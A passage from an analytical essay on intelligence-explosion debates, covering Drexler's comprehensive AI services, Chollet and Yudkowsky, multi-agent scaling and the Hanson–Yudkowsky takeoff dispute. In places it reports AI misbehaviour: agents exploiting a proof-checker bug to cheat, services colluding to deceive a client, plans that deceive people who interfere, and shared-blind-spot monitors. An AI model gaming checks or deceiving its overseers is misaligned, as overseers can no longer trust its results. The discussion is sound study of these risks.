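He had ordinary technical work in mind, such as inventing training algorithms, devising benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none needs a system that can do everything. Suppose one program finds a network design that learns from half as much data. Developers use the design to retrain a second program, which writes training software. The second program then writes better software, which speeds up the first program's next search. Both programs now do their jobs better,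 but neither has changed itself.

Parts of this loop existed by 2017, when programs were already finding network designs and training algorithms that outperformed those people had made. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that the laborious job of choosing hyperparameters (the settings developers fix before training starts) would always need human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper showing how a program could do it better than people.

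Drexler thought fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time, but programs would shorten the wait between having an idea and testing it. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, gives an older example. Researchers once had to work out by hand the formulas used to adjust a network's weights during training, and they had to do this for each family of networks. The software that automated this work was clearly not an agent, but it helped turn neural networks from a specialist's craft into a widely accessible field.

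The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on its first premise, that AI will eventually do everything people can do. Someone who doubts this has no reason to accept the conclusion. Believers in Good's ultraintelligent machine can't object on this ground, though, because they have already accepted the premise.

Automating every task also doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to developing their successors, but that friction and repeated work will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Drexler's model makes no assumption about pace, so it doesn't rule this out. But the same friction would presumably slow an agent that did all the research itself.

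### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler called the result of all this automation comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client in limited time and with limited resources. One service might translate contracts and another design aircraft wings. If no existing service can do what a client wants, a development service builds a new one. The collection can therefore take on any task, although no single system in it can. In the 2018 talk, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he avoided because people take it to mean an agent.

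Development services would also build and upgrade one another, a regress Drexler described as "loopy, not infinite". The model includes agents as products. A client could order software for a self-driving car, which is an agent, but the services that write the software don't have to be agents themselves.

Drexler thought that nearly complete automation of AI research would follow naturally from ordinary progress. He worried that people who expected no intelligence explosion until there was a self-improving agent would become complacent. Scott Alexander's summary in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gets Drexler's view wrong when it describes automating every part of AI research as an odd project that was nobody's first choice. Alexander also wrote that superintelligent services would not improve themselves, which is roughly true of any single service.

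Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, notes in *Comments on CAIS* that Drexler took a similar view of nanotechnology. Drexler had advocated manufacturing with atomic precision rather than building tiny machines that copy themselves.

### Learning and competence

Drexler thought the word "intelligent" had misled people. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, she would stop learning but keep her expertise. Learning and expertise usually go together in people, so it's easy to assume that a superintelligent machine must keep changing as it works.

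AI developers routinely separate a system's training from its use. After training has adjusted a network's weights, they can release a version with fixed weights that does its job without learning from it. A game-playing program trained with rewards, for example, can play without them once training is finished.

Drexler illustrated why this separation is useful with self-driving cars. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in a thousand years of driving. A car that learned only from its own experience would probably never encounter it, but a fleet of 100,000 cars would encounter it about a hundred times a year. The manufacturer can pool this experience, train new software on it, test the software and send it to every car. A car that rewrote its own program would have far less data, and nobody could test the result before it went on the road. Drexler concluded that self-modification is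 a poor default assumption about how AI will improve.

This is a good argument about cars, and probably about most products that companies sell in large numbers, but it doesn't show that fixed systems are safe. Rohin Shah pointed out that a network whose weights no longer change can still plan while in use if it has some external memory. He also thought that people might not notice a system acquiring a dangerous skill, because the system wouldn't have to practise. For example, an AI that wanted to cause a pandemic could read genetics textbooks until it was confident that its plan would work.

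### The translator

Drexler used language translation to illustrate a related distinction, between developing a system and using it. A program translates chemistry textbooks better if it knows chemistry, and novels better if it understands history and human motives. A superintelligent translator might know more about the world than anyone alive, but it only takes in a string of text and puts out another, and then the task is over. It has no reason to protect itself or acquire more computers, since neither would improve the sentence it is working on.

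Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that even a superintelligent system could have translating one page as its only goal. Instrumental convergence would not apply to such a goal.

A separate system develops the translator and runs again for each upgrade. This system's task is also bounded, since it receives texts and a limited amount of computing power and produces a translation program. The translator doesn't need to know how to build AI, and the system that develops it can use far more computing power than anyone would use to translate a page of text.

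He also expected optimisation to keep such systems focused, writing that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". If developers select for good translations and low running costs, a system that spends time on anything else will score worse.

This last point is weaker than it sounds, because a stray learned aim might use so little computation that training never removes it. Translation is also about the most favourable example Drexler could have chosen, because people can judge a translation without letting the translator act on the world. He admitted that he left open how many other tasks work the same way. Running a business can be divided into bounded tasks, such as preparing next year's budget, but the quality of the budget depends on what happens for years afterwards.

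### Does anyone need the agent?

Even if research doesn't need a self-improving agent, people might build one because it would be more useful, but Drexler replied that such agents "offer no compelling value". People want AI to drive cars, prove theorems and care for patients, and services could do all of this. Putting every ability inside one agent doesn't make any of them simpler. A self-improving machine still has to do everything an AI research organisation does, but with the parts hidden from outsiders.

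Separate services also let a client compare competing proposals, ask independent critics to review them, and test one component, such as a vision system, before using it in a larger system.

Drexler denied that competition would force people to give up control for speed. He distinguished participating in research, which makes the programs wait, from guiding it by setting objectives and monitoring it for danger, which don't. In the earlier example of a 100-day research round, people spent ten days reading the results and deciding what to do next. Drexler would let the programs continue during those ten days while people adjusted the objectives and watched from outside for trouble. People would be more closely involved in developing products, where the work includes finding out what customers want.

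This would reduce the delay, but people who only watch have less control than people who approve each step. Drexler's reassurance also assumes that basic research does little harm until somebody uses it in a product. That seems doubtful if the research programs are the first to use each new training method, because a flaw could then spread through several generations of programs before anybody examined a finished product.

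The claim about "no compelling value" is partly true by definition. Drexler counted both building an agent and coordinating other services behind a single interface as services. Whatever an agent could do therefore falls within comprehensive AI services, as he said himself. But a definition can't settle the engineering question of whether separate services would do the work as well and as cheaply as one integrated system.

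He wrote that somebody would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to achieve AGI.

### Many services and one utility function

Drexler disputed one possible defense of the older picture, that a large enough collection of superintelligent services would amount to a single superintelligent agent. He called the case for this idea "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one, and a group of rational agents can reach an outcome that every one of them would want to change. In the example of the board of directors, the group has circular preferences even though each member's preferences are consistent.

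A client can also use one service to check another. One might design a bridge while another tries to find faults in the design, and the client can consult the second directly. Treating the two services as one agent rules out this option by assumption.

Drexler thought that designers could easily prevent the services from colluding to deceive the client. They could use many different critics, any one of which could expose a deception, and give each critic only the information it needs and no memory of earlier cases. If ten independent critics each have an even chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is one in 1,024. But if the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spot, ten may be no more likely to notice the flaw than one.

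The reply rebuts the claim that a set of services must be a utility maximiser, but it does less to show that the services would be safe. A group can do a great deal of harm without maximising anything, and Drexler accepted that services might interact and produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended.

### Would integrated systems win?

Ngo agreed with some of this. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. For instance, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

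*Comments on CAIS* objects that even one very powerful service is hard to make safe, while weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks are hard to divide neatly among weak services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from essays and conversations and kept revising as he wrote. It isn't clear how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the sentences. A trained network might find its own way to divide the work, but people probably wouldn't understand the parts. Ngo argued that if such parts count as services, so do the lobes of the human brain. Many tasks also draw on the same abilities, so building one system that has them would be more efficient than building them again for each service.

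Powerful services raise the same worries as a powerful agent, because something has to decide which services to combine for a new task. To do this well, that overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, and it might also need training on very long projects. If it developed a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too, in which case they would again disagree about whether the split version could compete.

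Shah thought that modular systems, which are made of separately designed parts, usually do better when data and computing power are limited. With enough of both, and a large enough model, he expected an integrated system, a single network trained from raw input to final output, to do better on any particular task. Modular systems would therefore come first for the hardest tasks, and integrated ones would gradually replace them while people used new modular systems for even harder tasks. He expected this to continue until AI reached human level or a little beyond. He conceded that modular systems would cope better with situations unlike those in training.

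Drexler replied that it made little sense to train one system in this way to do everything. He questioned what single score could cover driving, organic chemistry and ancient Greek, and he expected few useful direct links between such fields. Even within one field, he thought separately trained parts could be more reliable. A system trained only on roads may rarely encounter a child running after a ball, but a general model of human behaviour could learn about this from playgrounds and then help with driving.

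Both sides had evidence. Shah noted that single networks had already replaced systems of hand-designed parts in computer vision and much of language processing. But by early 2019 nobody had trained one network to do a very wide range of jobs well, so Drexler's doubt was reasonable at the time.

### Building an agent out of services

Even if Drexler was right and services came first, somebody could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, give the pair access to the internet, and have something very like an agent. Shah at first suggested that this combination wouldn't seek power or survival, since each half would only do a bounded job. A commenter answered that a bounded planner asked to cure cancer could still produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah withdrew his claim and said the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan rather than the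 planner. He thought this was easier to deal with, because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. But someone in a hurry might carry out the plan without reading it.

Ngo described how this could happen without anyone setting out to build an agent. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep them. The remaining AI systems might then become a single system with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to *Comments on CAIS*, Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

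Drexler had listed many dangers. Advanced services would make it easier to build a harmful agent and would help criminals and hostile governments. Some services would sell well because they were addictive. His most vivid example is a reinforcement learning system with full internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system could bet that a company's shares will fall and then plant false news or crash a power grid. He also thought that research automation could make the more familiar risks of AI, such as accidents, misuse and lost jobs, arrive sooner than people expected.

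Drexler hoped that people would already have superintelligent services for security, which could detect and contain a hostile agent before it became too strong. This requires the services to exist before the agents do. He expected that order partly because he thought a general agent would need conceptual breakthroughs that the services would not. Shah added that existing training methods produced systems that optimise over limited periods, and that nobody knew how to use those methods to produce very long-term planning.

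Neither reason guarantees a long interval before general agents arrive. Drexler said that services would make an agent easier to build, so each improvement in them would shorten the time available to prepare. Anyone who thought a general agent would bring a decisive advantage would have a motive to build it before the defences were ready. Drexler's account is much more convincing about how AI research could accelerate than about why agents would arrive late.

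### After large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its general picture fitted the facts quite well, even though language models were unlike anything he had expected.

His biggest surprise was how general language models were. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He admitted that this weakened his argument about complexity "significantly (but not decisively)". He had said that packing broad abilities into one system would make it harder to build, but training on text had produced such a system without great difficulty, using the single objective of predicting the next word for subjects as different as organic chemistry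 and ancient Greek.

He found some of the other results reassuring. Language models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it, which was consistent with his distinction between learning and competence. They could also predict what people would approve of, an ability he had hoped for in 2019 as a way to check an AI's plans. Developers were using language models to produce training data for others, an early form of the research automation he had described.

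He was less reassured about agents. He thought that a language model has no goals of its own but can play a character who does, and that with the wrong prompt this character might propose a plan for world conquest. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had supposed, and likely to appear even though services had reduced their value.

Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument for a powerful unified agent. He instead recommended "open agencies", which are organisations of task-focused AI systems whose roles and plans people can inspect. If the task were to expand a port, for example, one system could propose several plans, others could look for faults, and a person could choose one. Further systems would then carry out separate parts of the chosen plan. He expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly or maliciously.

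### The predictions by 2026

Research automation is the part of the account that has held up best. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems write code, analyse papers and generate training data, and may later handle the whole development cycle. No system in that loop has to rewrite itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that is speeding up its work by delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though these systems can't yet develop a successor entirely by themselves. As Drexler predicted, this process doesn't involve the self-modifying program of the early literature.

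Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as a collection of improving services and not as an inscrutable independent agent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 441*). That fairly describes how most people first encountered language models.

Drexler's account is less accurate about the systems now doing AI research. He said that agents would be useful products of automated research, not necessary components of it. They may not be necessary, but developers have made them components anyway, because an agent that can run an experiment, notice a mistake and try again saves people a lot of time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), discussing OpenAI's description of its own researchers' work, reports that coding agents took off there in 2026, as they did nearly everywhere else.

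How much this counts against him depends on the kind of agent. His model always allowed for agents with bounded tasks, such as a program that spends a day fixing a piece of training software and then stops. Such a program is very different from an agent that has an open-ended goal and transforms itself. His forecast of specialisation was less accurate. A laboratory can use the same general model to write code, read papers and check results, changing only the instructions and the surrounding software for each job.

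Shah's prediction looks better on this point, since general models took over translation and many other jobs that once had their own systems. But modular design has survived where he expected it to, on tasks too hard for one model alone. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) covers systems that combine language models with search, tools and other models to handle such tasks. The dispute about which approach will go further isn't over. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) recommends societies of specialised models as a more attainable route to general ability than a single model that knows everything.

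Drexler has kept to his main position. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and says people can direct it through structured workflows without autonomous agents that pursue their own ends. Companies could still organise their systems this way. But the success of general models makes it harder to provide the varied, independent critics he proposes as a safeguard, because a developer may use the same model for every role.

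## Would superintelligence be one system or many?

A laboratory that runs ten thousand copies of one model could say that it has one AI or ten thousand. The difference matters to the argument for an intelligence explosion only if it affects what improves, how fast, or towards what aims. The single-system assumption is that one AI contains the decisive capability. In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, denied that any single mind, human or artificial, contains that capability.

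### Chollet's civilisation

In December 2017, Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published the reply.

Chollet argued that a brain solves problems only as part of a larger system, which includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never have read anything. Improving only an AI's "brain" would therefore be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase output if the rest of the line can't keep up.

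Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole improves itself. Billions of people have built up books, mathematics, computers and science over thousands of years, and this whole process, not any one person, will eventually produce superhuman AI. He concluded that such an AI, like any one of us, could not build a better AI by itself. It would become part of civilisation and contribute to it, as earlier tools did. In his view, civilisation has long been improving itself recursively, but progress has been roughly linear because when one part improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and smarter parts are harder to coordinate.

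The essay makes one claim about where intelligence lies and another about how fast it improves, and the first doesn't establish the second. Even if only civilisations build AI, a civilisation in which most researchers are programs might improve much faster than ours has.

### A hundred agents or one

Yudkowsky didn't see what the word "individual" added to Chollet's description of the theory. He wrote that it matters little whether there are a hundred agents or one, if together they seem "to behave in a coherent goal-directed way as seen from outside".

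Yudkowsky's answer is right about a hundred programs that cooperate to seize a power grid. But its condition about coherence is the goal assumption applied to a group, and Chollet's civilisation doesn't meet it. Countries fight, companies undercut each other and scientists try to prove their colleagues wrong, yet together they invented the computer. If superintelligence grew in the same way, Yudkowsky's answer wouldn't apply to it, but the claim about speed still could, because it doesn't require coherence.

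Some of Yudkowsky's other arguments meet Chollet more directly. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats chance across all possible problems, as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that our world is orderly, and that some methods can learn many more of its patterns than others. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent suits one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from $M$ heads and $N$ tails:

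$$P(\text{heads on the next toss}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds, and with enough tosses it works for any biased coin. A person can also notice when heads and tails alternate, which the rule can't detect. None of these learners is fully general, but each handles more cases than the one before.

Yudkowsky's best example was the game of Go. Human skill at Go is a form of intelligence stored in a civilisation, since players learn from teachers and old games, and no one person could rediscover it all. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that skill in three days by playing against itself, so one system can overtake what a whole culture knows about a subject. It is unclear how many subjects are like Go, because a Go program can simulate the game perfectly and learn at once who won, while someone testing a new way to train a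 large model may have to wait weeks for a result.

Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers running a thousand times as fast in a virtual world, with computers but no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for their programs to run. Even if that guess is wrong, it's hard to believe that progress would be no faster at all.

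Yudkowsky was less consistent about groups. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is slow. He also blamed the slowness of recent science on human bureaucracies, and didn't expect the same trouble within a single unified agent. If that is right, it does matter whether there are a hundred agents or one, unless the hundred can work together without those problems.

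Chollet's later work gives the individual system a larger role. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He designed his ARC benchmarks to test whether an AI can combine learned concepts in new ways. That ability belongs to the system taking the test, even if a civilisation supplied the concepts.

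### An explosion that is already social

Chollet used the social nature of intelligence to argue against an explosion. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, start from a similar idea and conclude that an explosion is already under way. They think the traditional picture of one titanic mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong, and expect intelligence to grow "like a city", through eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

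Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study, in which they and their colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often resembled a conversation among speakers with different views, who questioned and corrected one another. By prompting and strengthening this style, the researchers found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, but conversational behaviour increases when developers reward a model only for correct answers.

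This is weak evidence against the single-system assumption, because the whole conversation takes place inside one network working on one question for one user. It suggests that good reasoning needs several points of view, but not that they have to belong to separate systems.

Evans and colleagues also give historical evidence. Primates that live in larger groups are more intelligent. Language let knowledge accumulate, so each generation didn't have to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the economy those accounts helped run. They describe each of these changes as an earlier intelligence explosion, produced by a new kind of group rather than better brains.

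But brains matter too. Chimpanzees also live in groups, and a larger troop still wouldn't invent writing. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky cited the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain tissue had brought increasing returns over the last few million years. His earlier point that an AI, unlike a brain, can add hardware also applies here. These earlier explosions took place over very different lengths of time, so we can't use them to predict how fast the next one would be.

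Groups can also make their members less sensible. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) argues that humans are often collectively stupid, and that people forget this when they expect AI agents to be collectively intelligent because humanity is. Evans and colleagues would probably accept this, since they want designers to use a century of research on how a team's size, hierarchy and rules affect its work.

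### Groups as one route among several

Evans and colleagues reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise criticises the assumption, on which some forecasts of an explosion rely, that all intelligent beings fit on one scale from less to more. Genewein and colleagues do use such a scale, though only informally. It comes from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

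$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is how well system $\pi$ performs on task $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. The sum covers every task that a computer could simulate. The score depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, so one network would get the same score as a million programs that together behaved the same way.

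Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by its performance. A superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They say that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances.

Groups of human-level AIs are one of four proposed routes to superintelligence. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and recursive improvement, and all four could happen at the same time. If individual AIs stopped improving at roughly human level, developers could still run more of them. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. But if the computing power available for AI, including the gains from better algorithms, keeps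 growing about tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year.

The report distinguishes this kind of growth from improvement through specialisation. When members of a group specialise, they free up time and resources that the group can spend on further specialisation. Einstein, for example, couldn't have worked out general relativity if he'd had to farm and hunt for his own food. Today's groups of AIs gain mostly from working in parallel. Their specialists are usually the same general model with different instructions, and nobody knows whether such similar members can complement each other as a chemist and an engineer do.

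Genewein and colleagues also list what might slow this down. Data, money, energy and chips could run short, neural networks might prove inadequate, research might keep getting harder, and governments might intervene. Two other obstacles especially affect groups of AI systems.

An "abstraction barrier" might prevent an AI system from forming concepts that are missing from its training data. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack the necessary concepts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups might become superintelligent even if this barrier kept every member at human level. That seems possible for problems that need a lot of work with known ideas, but it is harder to see how a million copies of a model would find a concept that none of them can form.

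The other friction is evaluation. Once AIs are better than the people who grade them, developers need automatic tests, and a large group of agents is very good at finding flaws in tests.

### How much do more agents add?

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mainly speeds up work, and that on harder problems the benefit of each extra agent shrinks very quickly and may disappear. According to Naam, researchers who predict an explosion assume far larger gains than experiments have found, and the gap becomes enormous when they extrapolate to a billion agents.

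Naam's figures on AI research come mostly from an earlier post. OpenAI's use of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) grew 124-fold per researcher, but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Naam tentatively estimated that the feedback loop in AI software was between a tenth and a fifth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. He expects to revise the estimate as new data come in, and admits that there are fewer experiments on groups of agents than he would like.

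The difference between 124 and 1.6 is large but hard to interpret. The number of experiments may depend more on how many chips are free than on how many agents there are, and the agents may have used their tokens to choose better experiments. The difference is better evidence of a bottleneck somewhere in the laboratory than of a limit to what groups can do.

A simulation in *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) helps explain why the benefit of extra agents varies so much. It models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a project has 100 steps of one day each, and the longest chain of steps that must be done in order is 20. One agent would need 100 days, four would need at least 25, and a million would need 20.

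Toby Ord has measured more directly how much efficiency agents lose by working in groups. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group could finish in half the time. In general, $n$ agents do as well as one agent that uses about $n^{\lambda}$ times as many tokens as each of them, where $\lambda$ is less than 1. For ten agents, that multiple is between three and five. If the same pattern held for 10,000 agents, it would be between 81 and 625.

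Ord had hoped for a lower value of $\lambda$, which would have made an explosion less likely. Ord and Naam seem to draw opposite conclusions because they measure different things. Ord compares a group with a single agent that spends more tokens, while Naam asks how much harder a problem the group can solve. Suppose every tenfold increase in tokens lets one agent solve another 5 per cent of a set of hard problems. A single agent with 10,000 times the tokens would then solve another 20 per cent, and 10,000 agents would solve roughly another 10 to 14 per cent. The group achieves at least half of the single agent's gain, but even the single agent's gain is modest for a 10,000-fold increase in tokens.

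Naam's argument is most damaging if AI research depends on rare breakthroughs. But Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes, and extra agents could find such changes sooner. Large groups of agents have also had successes on very hard problems. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, though a hundred might have been enough.

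Noah Smith, who republished Naam's article on his blog, found it persuasive but wasn't sure how much it mattered, because the models themselves are improving so steadily. A group of better agents may also waste less effort. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to have to organise agents carefully, much as they build a company, but now thinks he was wrong because models are learning to organise the work themselves. Results still vary. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes agents at the software company Cursor that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a demonstration but fell far short of polished software.

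The limit on parallel work counts against a fast explosion whether the researchers are people or programs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts need to consider both how much research effort technology provides and how quickly it improves our ability to use that effort in parallel. It says an explosion is still probable once research is automated, but may come later.

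### What makes many systems act as one

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they start with the same knowledge and habits. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that copies should work together better than people do, because an improvement to one can be passed to all of them and each can understand what the others write. Genewein and colleagues add that copies can share what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights.

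But this works only while the copies stay nearly identical. An objector in the same discussion argues that a million separately trained specialists can't simply be merged into one model with all their skills, because training a model on one task slightly damages its performance on others. The objector adds that even having the same brain doesn't guarantee understanding, since programmers sometimes can't follow code they wrote the night before. A group of copies that specialize therefore loses some of its unity.

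A group that stays unified loses variety. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI makes this worse because researchers who use the same models develop similar ideas. But he suspects it is too early to say whether companies that rely on AI for research will suffer.

Copies of a model can have different aims even though they share the same weights. Two law firms could use one model on opposite sides of a lawsuit, and each copy would try to win for its own client. Whether the copies would act as one system depends on whether training has also given the model an aim of its own, and on what that aim refers to. If every copy wanted the world to contain more paperclips, they could cooperate without having agreed to, but if each wanted only to keep itself running, they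 would be rivals for the same computers.

Communication can unite agents that began with separate tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once, so a large organisation of AIs might not need layers of managers. They also describe a simulated mathematics conference at which agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents began to cheat too. But some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

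The agents shared a task and could all talk to one another, yet they didn't act as one. The experimenters thought the objectors could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for help. This fits Evans and colleagues' proposal for "institutional alignment", which would rely on roles and rules instead of each agent's good character. A courtroom, for example, depends on having a judge, lawyers and a jury, whoever they are. Bariach and Law similarly argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) that making each model well behaved isn't enough once agents work together.

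People may find such groups hard to supervise. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks nobody can keep track of more than about ten agents and wants governments to ban large groups. AI supervisors could watch far more agents, but if they are copies of the agents they supervise, they may miss the same things, as with Drexler's critics.

AIs also stay separate when they have different owners. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects power to remain spread among many AIs because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build and no leading developer is far ahead. These are reasons to doubt, as Robin Hanson did, that one company will leave all the others behind. They are weaker reasons to expect many independent minds, because ten rival companies could license the same model, and every copy would then have any unwanted aim the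 model had learned in training.

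## Does a fast take-off need one breakthrough in one place?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for months in blog posts about whether one AI project could outrun everyone else. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his explanation that capability would rise within weeks or hours, in one place, until the AI was far smarter than anything else. Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, and that the economy might then grow much faster. But he found it very hard to believe that one small project would capture most of that growth.

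People disagree about what general intelligence is made of. If it comes from a few deep design insights, whoever finds the last one could get far ahead of everyone else. If it takes many tools and much accumulated knowledge, no single discovery will give anyone a large lead, and many firms and countries will share the growth. So even if an intelligence explosion is possible with any architecture, its speed may depend on which architecture people find.

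### A few insights or thousands

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It sells almost nothing and plans to keep using its tools to make better ones until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

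The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. At a demonstration in 1968, Engelbart's team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s, Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled to the future and seen modern software, because tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

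Hanson also thought of intelligence as skill averaged over many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts. He compared one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" in his workshop.

Hanson also listed conditions that help one competitor get far ahead of the rest. One is "lumpy" design, in which quality depends on a few crucial choices. Information leaks have the opposite effect, because rivals copy the best ideas. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, but farming and industry had many winners. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

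Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better computer mouse did little for the brains of the people designing the next one, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would benefit at once. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, he expected a sudden jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, took the main point of this argument to be the advantage an AI gets from changing its own mental architecture. After a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that one team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world domination within weeks.

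One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that a working AI's code would probably be short and already well optimised, because the mind itself would come from learning. Neural networks have turned out rather like this, so an AI that rewrites its training code may gain little until someone spends weeks training a new network with the revised code.

Improvement loops that involve many people and machines are common and don't usually explode. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes Ramez Naam's example of the chipmaker Intel. Faster chips run better design software, which helps Intel's engineers design faster chips, yet by 2010 the company's growth was slowing. This shows that a feedback loop isn't enough for an explosion, but it is a limited test of Yudkowsky's claim because faster chips never made Intel's engineers smarter. Vinding's stronger point is that if a million times as many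 programmers suddenly went to work, chip production and energy would soon hold them back.

The history of language models partly supports both sides. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviews how their core design has improved. Progress was fairly uneven. The switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, made a huge difference in 2017 and 2018, while five later refinements that Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied together improved efficiency by less than 50%. But Google's researchers published the Transformer, and everyone else used it. A big insight therefore puts one project far ahead only if the insight stays secret or the project can exploit it before others catch up.

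### A slightly worse version comes first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual take-off. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very intelligent AI first. That version would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the very intelligent AI would bring. A superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world already very different from that of 2018, among rivals nearly as capable as itself.

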